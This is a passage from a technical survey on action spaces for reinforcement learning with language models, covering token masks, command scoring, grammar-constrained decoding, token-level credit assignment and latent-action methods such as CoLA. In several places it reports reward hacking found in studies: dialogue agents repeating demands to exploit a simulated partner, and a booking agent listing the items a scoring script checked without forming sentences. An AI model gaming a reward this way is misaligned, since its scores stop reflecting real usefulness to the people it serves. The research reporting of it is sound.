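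GRPO learns only from questions that get both right and wrong responses, and a wider mask might help by making these more common. Their share rose slightly, from 52.3% with 10 tokens to 54.4% with late widening to the whole vocabulary. But responses got longer, from about 8,150 tokens to 9,120, so the number of these questions per million tokens fell from 8.1 to 7.5. A further variant, which widened the mask only where the model was uncertain, reached 25.6%, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary schedule, in one run each.

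The code study and RLPT differ on the best mask size. Pang and colleagues found that 4 tokens worked best and that most of the benefit was gone by 32. Li, Mishra and colleagues didn't try 4, but 20 tokens did at least as well as 10, and allowing the whole vocabulary late in training did no visible harm. The difference could come from the subject matter, the model, the length of training or the tests. The code study evaluated every model with the 20 most likely tokens, which may favour models trained with the same limit, given what Ramamurthy and colleagues found about sampling the same way in training and testing.

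The two studies also seem to disagree about whether truncated sampling helps on its own. The code study applied the mask only during sampling. Its update used the full vocabulary and weighted each token by its training probability divided by its sampling probability. That weight is close to Z, so by the calculation above it reduces the mismatch without removing it. Even so, sampling from 20 tokens beat sampling from the whole vocabulary by five points, whereas Pang and colleagues attribute their gains to the matched support and not to top-k sampling, based on their ablations. The weights could reconcile the two results, because they shrink updates where the mask removes a lot of probability, which is also where the mismatch is worst. Li, Mishra and colleagues point out that changing the mask therefore changed both the responses and the size of the updates, so they can't say which helped.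 A run that kept their sampling settings but stored the mask and reused it in the update would separate the explanations.

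## What changes when the choices are whole commands?

An agent that plays a text game or works in a simulated kitchen acts through whole commands, such as "pick up the tomato", and the environment rejects anything else. A designer can give the model a list of permitted commands to pick from, or mask every token that would make a command invalid. The same model can behave quite differently with a list than with a mask, even if both permit the same commands.

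### Scoring a list of commands

GLAM, the command-scoring method from *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies the probabilities of each command's tokens and rescales the products to sum to one over the listed commands. If no command is the beginning of another, the resulting distribution is exactly the model's distribution over text, given that the text is one of those commands.

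Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, was trained to move around rooms described in words by choosing among six commands, including "turn left", "go forward" and "pick up". It succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps. A version that kept only the pretrained word representations still succeeded in less than 20% of episodes after 1.5 million steps.

They then varied the length of the list on a task that only required walking to an object. The shortest list had the three useful commands. A list of six added "pick up", "drop" and "toggle", and a list of nine also added "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". The pretrained model learned equally well with all three lists, while the other agents got worse as the list grew. The researchers suggest that the pretrained model quickly learned to discard useless commands. That fits Ahmadian and colleagues' view that pretraining has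 already narrowed the choice, but the evidence is weak because each setting had only two runs, nine commands is a tiny action space, and a pretrained model needs little training to rule out "sleep" in a walking task. A harder test would include commands that look sensible but fail.

### Long and short commands

Each extra token multiplies a command's score by a number below 1. If every token had a probability of 0.7, a two-token command would score 0.49 and a five-token command 0.17. This hardly mattered in GLAM, because its commands were all of similar length. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TWOSOME, a method meant for commands of any length. It divides the logarithm of each command's probability by its number of tokens or words before applying the softmax.

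Suppose a kitchen agent can choose between "chop" and "pick up the tomato". The model writes "chop" as two tokens, "ch" and "op", with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.95. It writes "pick up the tomato" as five tokens ("tomato" also splits in two), with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.98.

| Method | Score of "chop" | Score of "pick up the tomato" | Chance of "chop" | Chance of "pick up the tomato" |
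|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 57% | 43% |
| Divide by tokens | 0.44 | 0.68 | 39% | 61% |
| Divide by words | 0.19 | 0.61 | 24% | 76% |

Tan and colleagues prefer dividing by words. Once the model has written "ch", "op" is almost certain, so counting it as a separate token raises the average for "chop" even though the model made no real choice. But dividing by words tends to favour wordy commands, because predictable words such as "up" and "the" also raise the average.

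Normalisation also makes the agent explore more. If every command has N tokens, dividing the log-probabilities by N is the same as setting the temperature to N, which makes the policy more uniform. Some of TWOSOME's benefit could therefore come from extra exploration rather than from correcting for length.

Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on two salad-making tasks and two household tasks, with three runs each. Dividing by the number of words produced the best policy on all four. Without normalisation, which they describe as similar to GLAM, the agent learned quickly but suddenly got much worse on three of the four. Dividing by the number of tokens was steadier than no normalisation but slow on the salad tasks. None of the variants simply raised the temperature, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

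The designer has to supply a complete list of commands, since the agent can never use one that is missing. The wording also matters. Tan and colleagues found that leaving out "the" in "pick up the tomato" makes "tomato" extremely unlikely. When the GLAM researchers replaced commands with synonyms after training, such as "go forward" with "move ahead", performance fell by 87%.

### Answering with one token

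Scoring every command takes a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training a small PPO agent from scratch takes far less time and computation than their method, TWOSOME, even though the PPO agent needed more than 500,000 steps on the harder salad task and TWOSOME needed 80,000.

In *Reflect-RL* (Zhou, Du and Li, 2024), the model has about 500 valid commands to choose from at almost every step. The prompt lists them by number, and the model answers with the number of its choice. A mask removes every token that isn't one of these numbers. Since every answer is one token long, a command's length no longer lowers its probability.

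Whether the numbered list saves computation depends on how the program would otherwise score the commands. A language model compares the tokens in its input with one another, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the input's length. With a description of 500 tokens and 500 commands of five tokens each, scoring the commands separately and repeating the description each time takes about 128 million comparisons. The numbered list makes a single prompt of about 3,000 tokens, which takes about 9 million. The formula in *Reflect-RL* implies a much larger saving because it leaves out the comparisons between different commands on the list. But a scoring program that processes the description once and reuses the result would need only about 1.5 million comparisons, fewer than the numbered list.

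Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.56 billion parameters, to find and pick up a tomato in a simulated house. After supervised training on examples, reinforcement learning brought its success rate to 66%. Adding a second model that commented on the situation before each choice raised this to 74%. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage scored 0%. One reason may be that a label such as "17" has no meaning of its own, so the model first has to learn to look up its choice in the list. They did not compare the numbered list with command scoring on the same task. Their method also needs an environment that can correctly list the valid commands at every step, because a command such as "take tomato" is valid only where there is a tomato.

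### Masks set by rules

When there are too many possible commands to list, a designer can write rules that define which choices are valid. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested this in a small strategy game where an agent directs a worker to gather resources. At each step the agent picks the square of the unit it wants to command, the type of action and details such as a direction. There are usually only two units the agent can command, so a randomly chosen square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.3% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

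Their mask removed squares without a suitable unit. They proved that using the masked probabilities for both sampling and the update gives the correct policy gradient for the masked policy, as with the token masks above. They compared this with a penalty for invalid actions, a mask applied only in sampling, and removing the mask after training. The table shows the average return over four runs, where a return of 40 counts as solving the task.

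| Map | Mask | Best penalty setting | Mask in sampling only | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

The penalty failed on every map larger than 4 × 4 because, as with the KL penalty in the TrufLL experiments, the agent still had to find useful actions by chance.

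Applying the mask only during sampling creates a support mismatch. This didn't cause a collapse, but the policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map the agent needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% with the full mask. These effects are milder than the failures at Microsoft AI and DeepSeek, possibly because the game's rules set this mask. An invalid action stays excluded however likely the policy makes it, unlike a token outside a top-p mask.

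Removing the mask after training cut the agent's return by more than half on the two largest maps. The mask had blocked the gradient to invalid actions, so the agent had never learned to avoid them.

### Checking tokens against a grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding applies the same idea to text. A grammar is a set of rules that define which strings are valid, such as the syntax of a programming language. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text written so far and returns the tokens that can come next, and the software masks all others. The method doesn't need a list of valid outputs, so it works even when there are infinitely many.

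Grammar-constrained decoding needs a parser that can handle the model's tokens. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls the mismatch between tokens and the grammar's symbols the main source of complexity. One token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a comma, while a variable name may span three tokens.

A more basic problem is that the parser checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model writes strings of five binary digits and assigns equal probability to all 32. The grammar allows any string that starts with 1, but a string that starts with 0 can only continue with zeros. There are 17 valid strings, 16 starting with 1 plus 00000, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But both digits are valid at the first step, so the masked model writes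 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. As a result, 00000 has a probability of 1/2 and each of the other valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish with a valid string, and then rescale. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying each by the token's probability of 1/2 gives weights of 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. The chance is rarely practical to calculate, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all valid endings. GLAM avoids this calculation by scoring every command to its end. TWOSOME's normalisation deliberately departs from the model's own distribution.

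In reinforcement learning, the distortion mainly gives training a worse starting point. If 00000 earns no reward, half of the first samples are wasted, but training then lowers the probability of starting with 0. A masked policy can represent any distribution over the valid strings, given a suitable probability for each digit. The distortion could do lasting damage if it made the correct branch so rare that the model hardly ever sampled it.

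### Training under a grammar

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, used reinforcement learning to correct such errors. In their example, a model would most likely write "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. It picks "real" from the unlikely tokens that remain and ends up with "real disaster", even though the grammar also allowed the correct phrase, "major success".

For each input, the model writes three outputs under the grammar mask. A fourth comes from beam search, which follows several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable. A frozen copy of the original model provides the reward, so the method doesn't need correct answers. Half of the reward measures how likely the output is given the input, and the other half measures how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. RLOO turns the rewards into advantages.

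The team tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on translating English into written labels for signs, sorting research abstracts into fields, and finding names in text. The baseline was the untrained model under the same grammar, always taking the most likely valid token. Training improved the score in all nine combinations of model and task, by 1.0 to 22.8 points and by 9.8 on average. On finding names, however, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search, while the trained model scored 78.7 without it. The team trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

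Tuccio and colleagues apply the mask in sampling but compute the update from probabilities over the full vocabulary, which is a support mismatch. They do this because rescaling can make an output look probable even when the model gave every token in it a low probability. Training evidently didn't collapse, perhaps because, as in the strategy game, fixed rules set the mask and it stays on after training, so the output can't contain a forbidden token. The KL penalty may also have helped. They didn't test an update with masked probabilities, so it is unclear whether the mismatch helped or hurt.

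Another option is to leave the vocabulary open and reward valid structure. *RL-Struct* (2025) does this with GRPO and reports that the model learns to produce valid structure first and correct content later. A model trained this way doesn't depend on a mask once deployed, but during training it has to produce some valid outputs without one before it can learn from them.

Grammar masks also depend on the designer getting the grammar right. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines what happens when the constraint doesn't match the code the user wants. When the constraint did match, constrained decoding helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. A grammar that is too strict can exclude the right answer or leave the model no way to refuse. Changing the grammar in GrammarRL also requires retraining.

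### Credit within a command

Generating a command piece by piece keeps each choice small. In Huang and Ontañón's game, a 24 × 24 map has about 3 billion combinations of unit, action and details, but the network chooses each part separately and needs fewer than 1,200 logits. Text generation works similarly, except that each token also depends on the ones before it. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, which introduced a method called ETPO, commands are pieces of code of up to 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,016. That allows about 10¹¹⁵³ commands but requires only 8.2 million token evaluations for each one the model writes. Working token by token makes the update manageable, but it may not make a good command any easier to find.

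Choosing whole commands also makes it harder to tell which tokens deserve credit when a command succeeds. *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that wants coffee and can choose "Walk to kitchen", "Walk to coffee table" or "Walk to TV". Only the kitchen has a coffee machine. GLAM and TWOSOME update the command as a whole, so they don't single out "kitchen" as the token that mattered. If the commands are equally likely and only the kitchen earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1/3 both before and after "Walk to", and rises to 1 with "kitchen". An algorithm that tracks these values gives "Walk to" no credit and "kitchen" a credit of 2/3.

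Treating every token as a separate step of the game would provide such values, but it can change which command is best. Agents usually discount later rewards, for example by a factor of 0.95 per step, so that they prefer to finish sooner. Suppose a two-token command earns 0.9 and a five-token command earns 1. Each takes one step in the game, so the longer command is better. But if the discount applies to every token, the first token of the short command has a value of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, while the first token of the long command has a value of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The agent therefore learns to prefer the short command, even though it earns less. For a 128-token command that earns 1, the first token has a value of about 0.0015.

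Wen and colleagues' method, policy optimization with action decomposition (POAD), applies a discount only between commands. Within a command, each token has the value of the best command it can still lead to. Choosing the best token at every step therefore produces the best command, so the token-level optimum matches the command-level one. Removing the discount between commands as well would also make the two optima match, but both POAD and TWOSOME performed worse without any discount in a test on one household task.

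ETPO uses the same discount rule and adds a KL penalty at every token. It trains a second network to predict the value Q of each possible token, and then moves the policy towards

π_ref × exp(Q/β), rescaled to sum to one

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and β the strength of the penalty. The match with the command-level optimum survives because the KL divergence for a whole command equals the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens.

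Wen and colleagues compared POAD with TWOSOME on the same kitchen and household tasks, using a newer 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three runs each. POAD's final results matched or beat TWOSOME's, and it learned faster and varied less between runs. Discounting every token gave worse results than POAD, and the gap was larger in a programming environment with commands of up to 128 tokens, as expected from the calculation above. Wen and colleagues also tested the trained agents on six new variations of a cooking task, such as heating a pizza instead of a pancake. The average return was 0.74 for POAD, 0.69 for TWOSOME and 0.11 for the untrained model.

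The evidence for ETPO is weaker. Researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write machine-learning code for 14 datasets, and recorded the best ROC AUC found in 500 attempts. ROC AUC is a classifier score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ETPO averaged 0.809, PPO on whole commands 0.801, and the untrained model 0.797. PPO improved faster than ETPO at first but was less stable later. Neither paper's main experiments include GLAM. The closest comparison is TWOSOME's version without normalisation, which Tan and colleagues tested on a different Llama model.

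POAD and ETPO don't require the designer to list every command, so they can be used to write code. But they need a numerical reward for each command and a network that can predict the value of an unfinished one. If those predictions are poor, the methods will assign credit incorrectly.

### Grouping tokens into larger actions

*MA-RLHF* (2024) takes the opposite approach by grouping tokens into larger units, called macro actions, for training on human feedback. Grouping leaves the number of possible responses unchanged, since a group of five tokens still has V⁵ possible values, but it puts fewer decisions between a choice and the final reward. PPO's usual way of computing advantages multiplies the weight of later information by a factor, such as 0.95, for every decision in between. With that factor, the final reward would directly affect the first of 50 separate tokens with a weight of 0.08,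 compared with 0.63 for the first of ten groups of five.

Larger groups also make clipping stricter if the algorithm uses one probability ratio per group. Five tokens with a ratio of 1.05 each are within the usual limit of 1.2, but the product of their ratios is 1.28, which exceeds it. In the extreme case, the whole response is a single group. Ahmadian and colleagues used REINFORCE this way and outperformed PPO.

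That result suggests that assigning credit to groups of tokens can work well, while POAD's results favour assigning it to each token. The best group size probably depends on how accurately the value network can estimate the value of unfinished text. If its estimates are good enough to show that "kitchen" was the decisive word, grouping loses that information, but if they aren't, separate values for each token mostly add errors. The designer also has to decide where to split the text. Groups of a fixed length are simple but cut through words and phrases, while splitting at phrase boundaries requires a parser or some other rule.

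## Can a small set of choices be learned from text?

When a designer can't list the choices, as in a conversation or a proof, latent-action methods learn a small set of codes from existing text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to choose codes, and a separate part of the model turns them into words. The approach began in dialogue research, as a way to stop reinforcement learning from ruining a system's language. It seems to protect the language, though perhaps mainly because reinforcement learning doesn't change the part that writes the words. The evidence that it makes reinforcement learning more effective is mixed.

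### Word-by-word training in dialogue

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each side privately valued the items at a total of 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then trained with REINFORCE, which treated every word as an action and the agent's points as the reward.

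When the researchers updated both negotiating agents, the messages drifted from human language. To limit the drift, they kept one agent fixed and followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on human dialogues. With these changes, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Some of that rise may come from different bargaining rather than worse English.

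Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the fixed partner from 5.4 to 7.1. Its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations ending in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues found that their reward-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This tactic worked better on the fixed partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing.

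### One choice per reply

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, returned to the negotiation task with a different action space. In their system, an encoder reads the conversation and picks a latent action, and a decoder writes the reply from that action. The latent action consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10¹³ combinations, but the encoder computes only 200 probabilities. Both parts first learn from human dialogues. Reinforcement learning then updates only the encoder, which makes one decision per reply instead of one per word.

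The table compares this system with a word-level system that had one supervised update for every four reinforcement learning updates, like the agent of Lewis and colleagues. The last column shows how many different replies each system used across all test negotiations.

| Negotiation | Perplexity | Reward | Deals | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
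| Word-level, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent actions, before reinforcement learning | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent actions, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The two systems earned similar rewards, but the word-level one did so with only five replies. The simulated partner would eventually give in to repeated demands for the hat and ball, and the word-level system had learned to exploit this.

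The damage was worse on MultiWoz, a set of conversations about booking trains, hotels and restaurants. Here the reward was the success rate, which measures whether the system's replies contain everything the user asked for.

| Booking | Perplexity | BLEU | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 3.98 | 18.9 | 61.0% |
| Word-level, after | 17.11 | 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Latent actions, before reinforcement learning | 4.05 | 19.1 | 57.4% |
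| Latent actions, after | 5.22 | 12.8 | 79.2% |

The word-level system learned to list the items the scoring script checked for, such as train numbers and days, without forming sentences. Adding one supervised update for every 100 reinforcement learning updates improved its language but limited its success rate.

Zhao and colleagues changed several things at once, so these results don't show how much the smaller action space helped. Making only one decision per reply also makes it easier to assign credit. Freezing the decoder may explain much of the difference in language, since reinforcement learning can't damage a network it doesn't update.

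A frozen decoder can still write badly if it receives an unfamiliar latent action. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the discrete values with continuous ones, training often diverged. They suspect that exploration reached values the decoder had never received during supervised training. Success was also lower in a version where a second network chose the latent actions during supervised training after seeing the correct reply. The decoder then relied on information that the encoder wouldn't have in use, and success before reinforcement learning was 45.8% instead of 57.4%.

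Latent actions also don't fix a poor reward. In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) tested LAVA, a later latent-action system whose reward was the same kind of success rate on recorded conversations. LAVA scored 94.8% on that measure, while the people in the recordings scored 82.3%. But when paid users talked to LAVA, only 63% said they had achieved their goal. AuGPT, a system built on GPT-2 without reinforcement learning, scored 67.2% on the recordings and 91% with users.

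AuGPT was trained on far more text, so comparing the two systems provides little evidence about latent actions. The gap between LAVA's two scores is more informative. The automatic measure inserts the system's replies into an old conversation, where the user's next message stays the same whatever the system writes. A system can therefore score well with replies that make no sense in context. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of measure too, so their 79% may also overstate how well their system would serve real users.

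### A code for every token

*BWArea Model* (2024) brought latent actions to general language models, dividing the work in a way inspired by the brain areas that produce and understand speech. LAMDA-RL's code page, *Pre-trained Models of BWArea Model*, describes a version with 64 codes and 2.7 billion parameters. In *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers built a larger system, CoLA, around Llama-3.1-8B.

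CoLA also has 64 codes, but its policy, which has 2 billion parameters, chooses a new one for every token. A language world model, which is Llama with a few extra layers, then generates the token given that code. An inverse dynamics model with 1 billion parameters infers which code fits a piece of existing text. Training has up to four stages.

| Stage | Task | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the codes | Assign a code to each token of a text, then predict the token from the code and the earlier text | Inverse dynamics model, extra layers |
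| Imitation | Predict the code from the earlier text alone | Policy |
| Fine-tuning, for harder tasks | Predict the tokens of example answers, given codes | Llama |
| Reinforcement learning | Choose codes that lead to a high reward | Policy |

Suppose the training text in the running example continues with "But" after the line of arithmetic. The inverse dynamics model reads the line and the word "But", and assigns, say, code 17. The world model reads the line and code 17, and learns to predict "But". The policy reads only the line, and learns how likely code 17 is. During reinforcement learning, the policy samples a code and the world model outputs the most likely token for it. If code 17 leads to a good answer, the update makes the policy more likely to choose it in similar states.

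The first stage can fail if the inverse dynamics model uses only a few of the codes. This happened with a standard method that matches each piece of text to the nearest code. Jia and colleagues instead had the network score all 64 codes and sample one, with a small entropy bonus to keep the choices varied. Because there are only 64 codes, the bonus can't spread probability over a long tail of unlikely choices.

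With the correct code, the world model's average prediction loss on unseen text was 0.45, compared with 1.77 for the original Llama, so the typical probability of the right token rose from about 0.17 to 0.64. This overstates how much better the world model became at predicting text, because the inverse dynamics model chose the code after seeing the token, which made the code a hint. In use, the policy has to choose a code without seeing the token. When Jia and colleagues averaged the world model's predictions over the policy's choices, the result was close to Llama's original distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.09.

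The codes limit CoLA to at most 64 different tokens in any state, because the world model always writes the most likely token for a given code. The world model is frozen during reinforcement learning, so training can't change which tokens those are. CoLA therefore behaves much like a fixed mask learned from text. The policy still makes a decision at every token, so CoLA doesn't reduce the number of decisions between a choice and its reward, unlike the dialogue system of Zhao and colleagues or the macro actions in the previous section.

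### Did the codes improve reinforcement learning?

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, CoLA scored 41.0% and an ordinary Llama model scored 36.0% after both had learned from the same worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised CoLA, which uses codes, by 1.4 points to 42.4%, and Llama, which doesn't, by 2.2 points to 38.2%. CoLA's lead therefore came entirely from the stages before reinforcement learning.

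CoLA's score rose from 42.4% to 68.2% when it searched over many possible solutions, compared with 63.2% for the best search with the ordinary model. However, a separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored the solutions during the search, so much of CoLA's gain came from using a far larger model.

Jia and colleagues also trained both models in two text-based environments, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for simple science experiments.

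| Model | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, before reinforcement learning | 68.6 | 67.9 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Tokens, after | 68.6 | 71.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Codes, before reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 70.9 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| Codes, after | 77.9 | 74.6 | 28.4 | 21.8 |

Here reinforcement learning did help more with codes, adding an average of 2.8 points compared with 0.7 without them. But CoLA was already ahead by an average of 5.2 points before reinforcement learning began, and its final lead was 7.2.

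Before reinforcement learning, CoLA was trained on 200 billion tokens of additional text, including mathematics and code. To check whether the extra data or parameters explained its results, Jia and colleagues gave ordinary Llama models more training or more layers. These models then produced less varied text and had worse general knowledge. But they were trained on at most 5 billion additional tokens, and the check didn't cover mathematics or agent tasks, so the additional text could still have given CoLA some of its initial advantage.

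The codes sped up learning most clearly on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward had one part for using the required answer format and another for being correct. CoLA learned the format after about 10 steps and the ordinary model after about 20, but both then got only 10–15% of the answers right, which the researchers attribute to the limits of Llama.

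Codes may help exploration by making responses more varied. Jia and colleagues compared continuations of the same text and found that choosing codes at random produced more variety in meaning than sampling from the ordinary model. But variety is useful only if some of the additional responses earn a reward, and the Countdown result suggests they don't always.

### Preference training without a KL penalty

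Jia and colleagues also tested whether codes reduce reward hacking. They trained reward models to prefer answers written in the style of academia, business, entertainment or literature, and used them to train CoLA and an ordinary Llama model. GPT-4 then judged which model's answers better fitted the intended preference. CoLA won on three of the four styles with a KL penalty of 0.01, and on all four without a penalty.

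Removing the penalty slightly improved CoLA but made the ordinary model much worse. After training on the academic style, the ordinary model answered a question about the longest river in Africa with "As a researcher, I would like to clarify what you mean". It gave much the same reply when asked to translate a simple French sentence, which CoLA translated correctly. CoLA's samples also had flaws. When asked to design an algorithm, it said that as an AI language model it couldn't, then gave generic advice.

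This is good evidence that CoLA is harder to break with these reward models. It is weaker evidence that a small action space helps, because reinforcement learning updated only the policy in CoLA but the whole ordinary model. Jia and colleagues suggest that the frozen world model keeps the language stable. A fairer comparison would train a similar number of parameters at the token level and freeze the rest. The researchers had built such a model, with eight trainable layers on top of a frozen Llama, to check the effect of extra parameters, but they didn't use it for preference training.

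The KL penalties aren't quite equivalent either, because CoLA's applies to codes rather than tokens. Different codes can lead to the same token, so the KL divergence between two policies over codes is always at least as large as the divergence between the next-token distributions they produce. The same coefficient of 0.01 can therefore restrain CoLA more for the same change in its text. This doesn't affect the more striking result, the comparison without a penalty.

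Codes also seemed to protect older skills during supervised fine-tuning, when Llama's parameters change. After fine-tuning on the four styles, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by an average of about 13 points for the ordinary model and about 1 point for CoLA. Freezing the world model can't fully explain this difference, because it was not frozen at this stage. The codes may supply information about the style, so Llama's parameters have less to learn.

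### Conversations about images

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) extended CoLA to models that take both images and text. The system chooses from 128 codes instead of 152,000 tokens, and again freezes the world model during reinforcement learning.

The main difficulty was that text with matching images is scarce, and codes learned from too little of it may not cover enough kinds of conversation. The researchers therefore trained a small network, called a projector, to convert the model's internal representation of a text into the kind it would produce if the text came with an image. A second projector converts the result back, and training penalises any difference from the original, so the first projector can also learn from text that has no image.

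The team compared codes with tokens on role-playing and personalised conversation, using four reinforcement learning algorithms and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Another language model scored the answers, and the results are these scores divided by the score of a reference answer. Codes did better in 29 of 32 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two. These are the broadest results for latent actions so far, although the reported variation comes from repeating the evaluation, not the training.

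The average gain was 0.056 with the smaller model and 0.024 with the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that much larger models would benefit.

Part of the gain also came from additional data. With GRPO and the smaller model, the average score was 0.831 with tokens and 0.893 with codes. When Li, Lang and colleagues learned the codes without the text-only data, the score was 0.865, so almost half of the advantage over tokens was lost. Responses sampled with codes were also more varied. On the role-playing task, the average similarity between responses to the same prompt was about 0.93 with tokens and 0.80 with codes.

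### Symbols for repeated phrases

*Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent action" in a different sense. Agents often repeat the same text, such as the format of a call to a search tool. Latent action reparameterization (LAR) finds frequent phrases with predictable continuations and adds a new symbol to the vocabulary for each. This makes the action space at each step slightly larger, but the agent needs fewer steps.

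The model learns the symbols by distillation. A frozen copy reads the original text, while the model being trained reads a version with symbols in place of the phrases and learns to match the copy's predictions for the remaining tokens. To do this, it has to learn that the symbols mean the same as the phrases they replace. Training updates only about 0.1% of the parameters.

The table compares LAR with the best of three standard ways of prompting the same model. The percentages in brackets show the change in token count compared with a plain agent.

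| Model | Trivia questions | Programming | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best prompting | 77.84 | 53.64 | 36.73 |
| Qwen3-8B, LAR | 80.09 (−27.1%) | 54.30 (−9.2%) | 39.84 (−2.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best prompting | 75.50 | 33.11 | 24.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAR | 72.46 (−23.3%) | 35.10 (−9.8%) | 28.30 (−20.8%) |

LAR saved tokens in every case and scored higher in all but one. Huang and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO in a smaller test on trivia questions. With LAR, Llama's scores rose faster and Qwen's were steadier. This suggests that LAR could also help reinforcement learning, but the test was a side experiment on one task.

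The researchers also replaced more and more of the text with symbols. Performance improved at first, then fell abruptly once the symbols began to replace details that differ from task to task. For example, a search for "Next British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour" needs those exact words, which a general symbol for searching can't convey.

### What the codes cost

CoLA's codes have a similar limit. Suppose the next token could be any of 1,000 three-digit numbers. The codes make at most 64 of them available, and if the right one isn't among them, reinforcement learning on the policy can't make the model produce that token. The model may be able to write the number in smaller pieces, and in most contexts there are probably far fewer than 64 plausible options. Pang and colleagues measured how often their top-k mask leaves out a token that a correct answer needs, but nobody seems to have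 done the same for CoLA's codes.

Fine-tuning the world model can make other tokens available, and Jia and colleagues found they needed this stage for preference training, harder mathematics and agent tasks. But when the inverse dynamics model supplied the codes during fine-tuning on mathematics, CoLA scored only 25.0% on MATH-500, compared with 41.0% when the policy supplied them. The researchers think the world model had overfitted to codes containing too much information about the next token. Zhao and colleagues had much the same problem in 2019, when their decoder learned from latent actions chosen with knowledge of the reply.

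A top-k mask needs no training, whereas CoLA learned its codes from 200 billion tokens and then trained its policy on 100 billion of those tokens. Adding the codes also lowered Llama's accuracy on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems, from 39.7% to 34.2% before any fine-tuning. Each new base model needs its own codes. Jia and colleagues tested a second base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but only confirmed that the loss fell and that the codes stayed in use.

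The smaller action space didn't speed up reinforcement learning in the image experiments either. Training took 8% longer overall than with tokens. Updating the policy took 14% less time, but sampling responses took 13% longer because the model had to choose a code before each token.

The largest model trained by reinforcement learning on codes in these experiments was built on an 8-billion-parameter base model, far smaller than the Microsoft AI model trained with stored masks.

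The codes are also hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues looked at which words each code tended to produce, and some of the groups made sense. One code often produced the names of programming languages, and another produced related words such as "give" and "offering". But Li, Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what their codes mean. A code that usually produces one kind of word may do something else in an unusual context, so a list of typical words doesn't reliably show what a policy has learned.

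### Codes are not hidden reasoning

CoLA's reasoning stays readable even though people can't interpret its codes, because the model still writes an ordinary token at every step. Each code affects only the next token, and the policy chooses the next code from the text written so far, so the codes can't store intermediate results for later steps. In the dialogue system of Zhao and colleagues, a latent action lasts for a whole reply, but it too affects the conversation through the words. LAR's symbols stay in the text, but each one stands for a known phrase, so a reader can look it up.

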